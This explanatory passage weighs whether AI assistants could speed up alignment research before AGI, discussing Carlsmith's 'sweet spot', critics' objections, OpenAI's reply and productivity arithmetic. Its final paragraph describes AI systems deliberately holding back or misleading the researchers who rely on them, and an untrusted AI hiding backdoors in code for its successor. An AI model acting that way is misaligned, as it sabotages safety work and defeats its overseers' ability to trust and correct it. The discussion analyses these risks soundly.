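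There are reasons to expect either result. Conceptual safety research needs little computing power, so waiting for chips would hold it back less. But progress on capabilities is usually easier to measure, and assistants have improved fastest at work that is easy to check. Companies can influence the ratio by giving safety teams more computing power and earlier access to the best models.

Some safety work won't go faster at all. Governments take time to negotiate agreements, and finding out how a safeguard performs over a year of real use takes a year. In the example where assistants triple the speed of everything else, people would have two years for this work instead of six. A shorter interval can therefore make AGI more dangerous even if safety researchers get just as much done.

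The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed such plans in two 2025 essays, *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can help a great deal with safety but cannot yet overpower people if its goals turn out to be wrong. He expects experimental alignment research to be easier to automate safely than conceptual research, and hopes that experimental progress will help with the conceptual work.

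Critics of the plan object that an AI able to make a real difference to alignment research would already be close to AGI. They say it would need to understand people, AI and strategy very well, and people would have to trust it before they had solved the problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI replied in 2022 that the system could be narrower, since it would need human-level ability only in the areas that matter for alignment research.

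The objection is weaker for experimental work. If a safety researcher spends 60 per cent of her time writing code and running experiments, and an assistant makes that part four times as fast, she would get about 1.8 times as much done. Today's agents need frequent correction and may not be that good yet, but such an assistant wouldn't need to be anywhere near AGI.

The objection is much more convincing for conceptual work, because models still do badly at judging philosophical arguments and at open-ended research. If models become good at this kind of judgement only shortly before they can do everything else, safety researchers might have just a few months of help with their hardest questions.

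An assistant could also sabotage the work. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that deliberately hold back or mislead the people who rely on them. Bengio asked AI companies not to use an untrusted AI to design the next one, because it could hide backdoors in code that nobody fully understands. He isn't against using AI for safety research, which is one of the three purposes of Scientist AI. But if the companies' current systems can't be trusted with this research and Scientist AI takes several more years to build, much of the interval could be over before safety researchers have an assistant they can trust.
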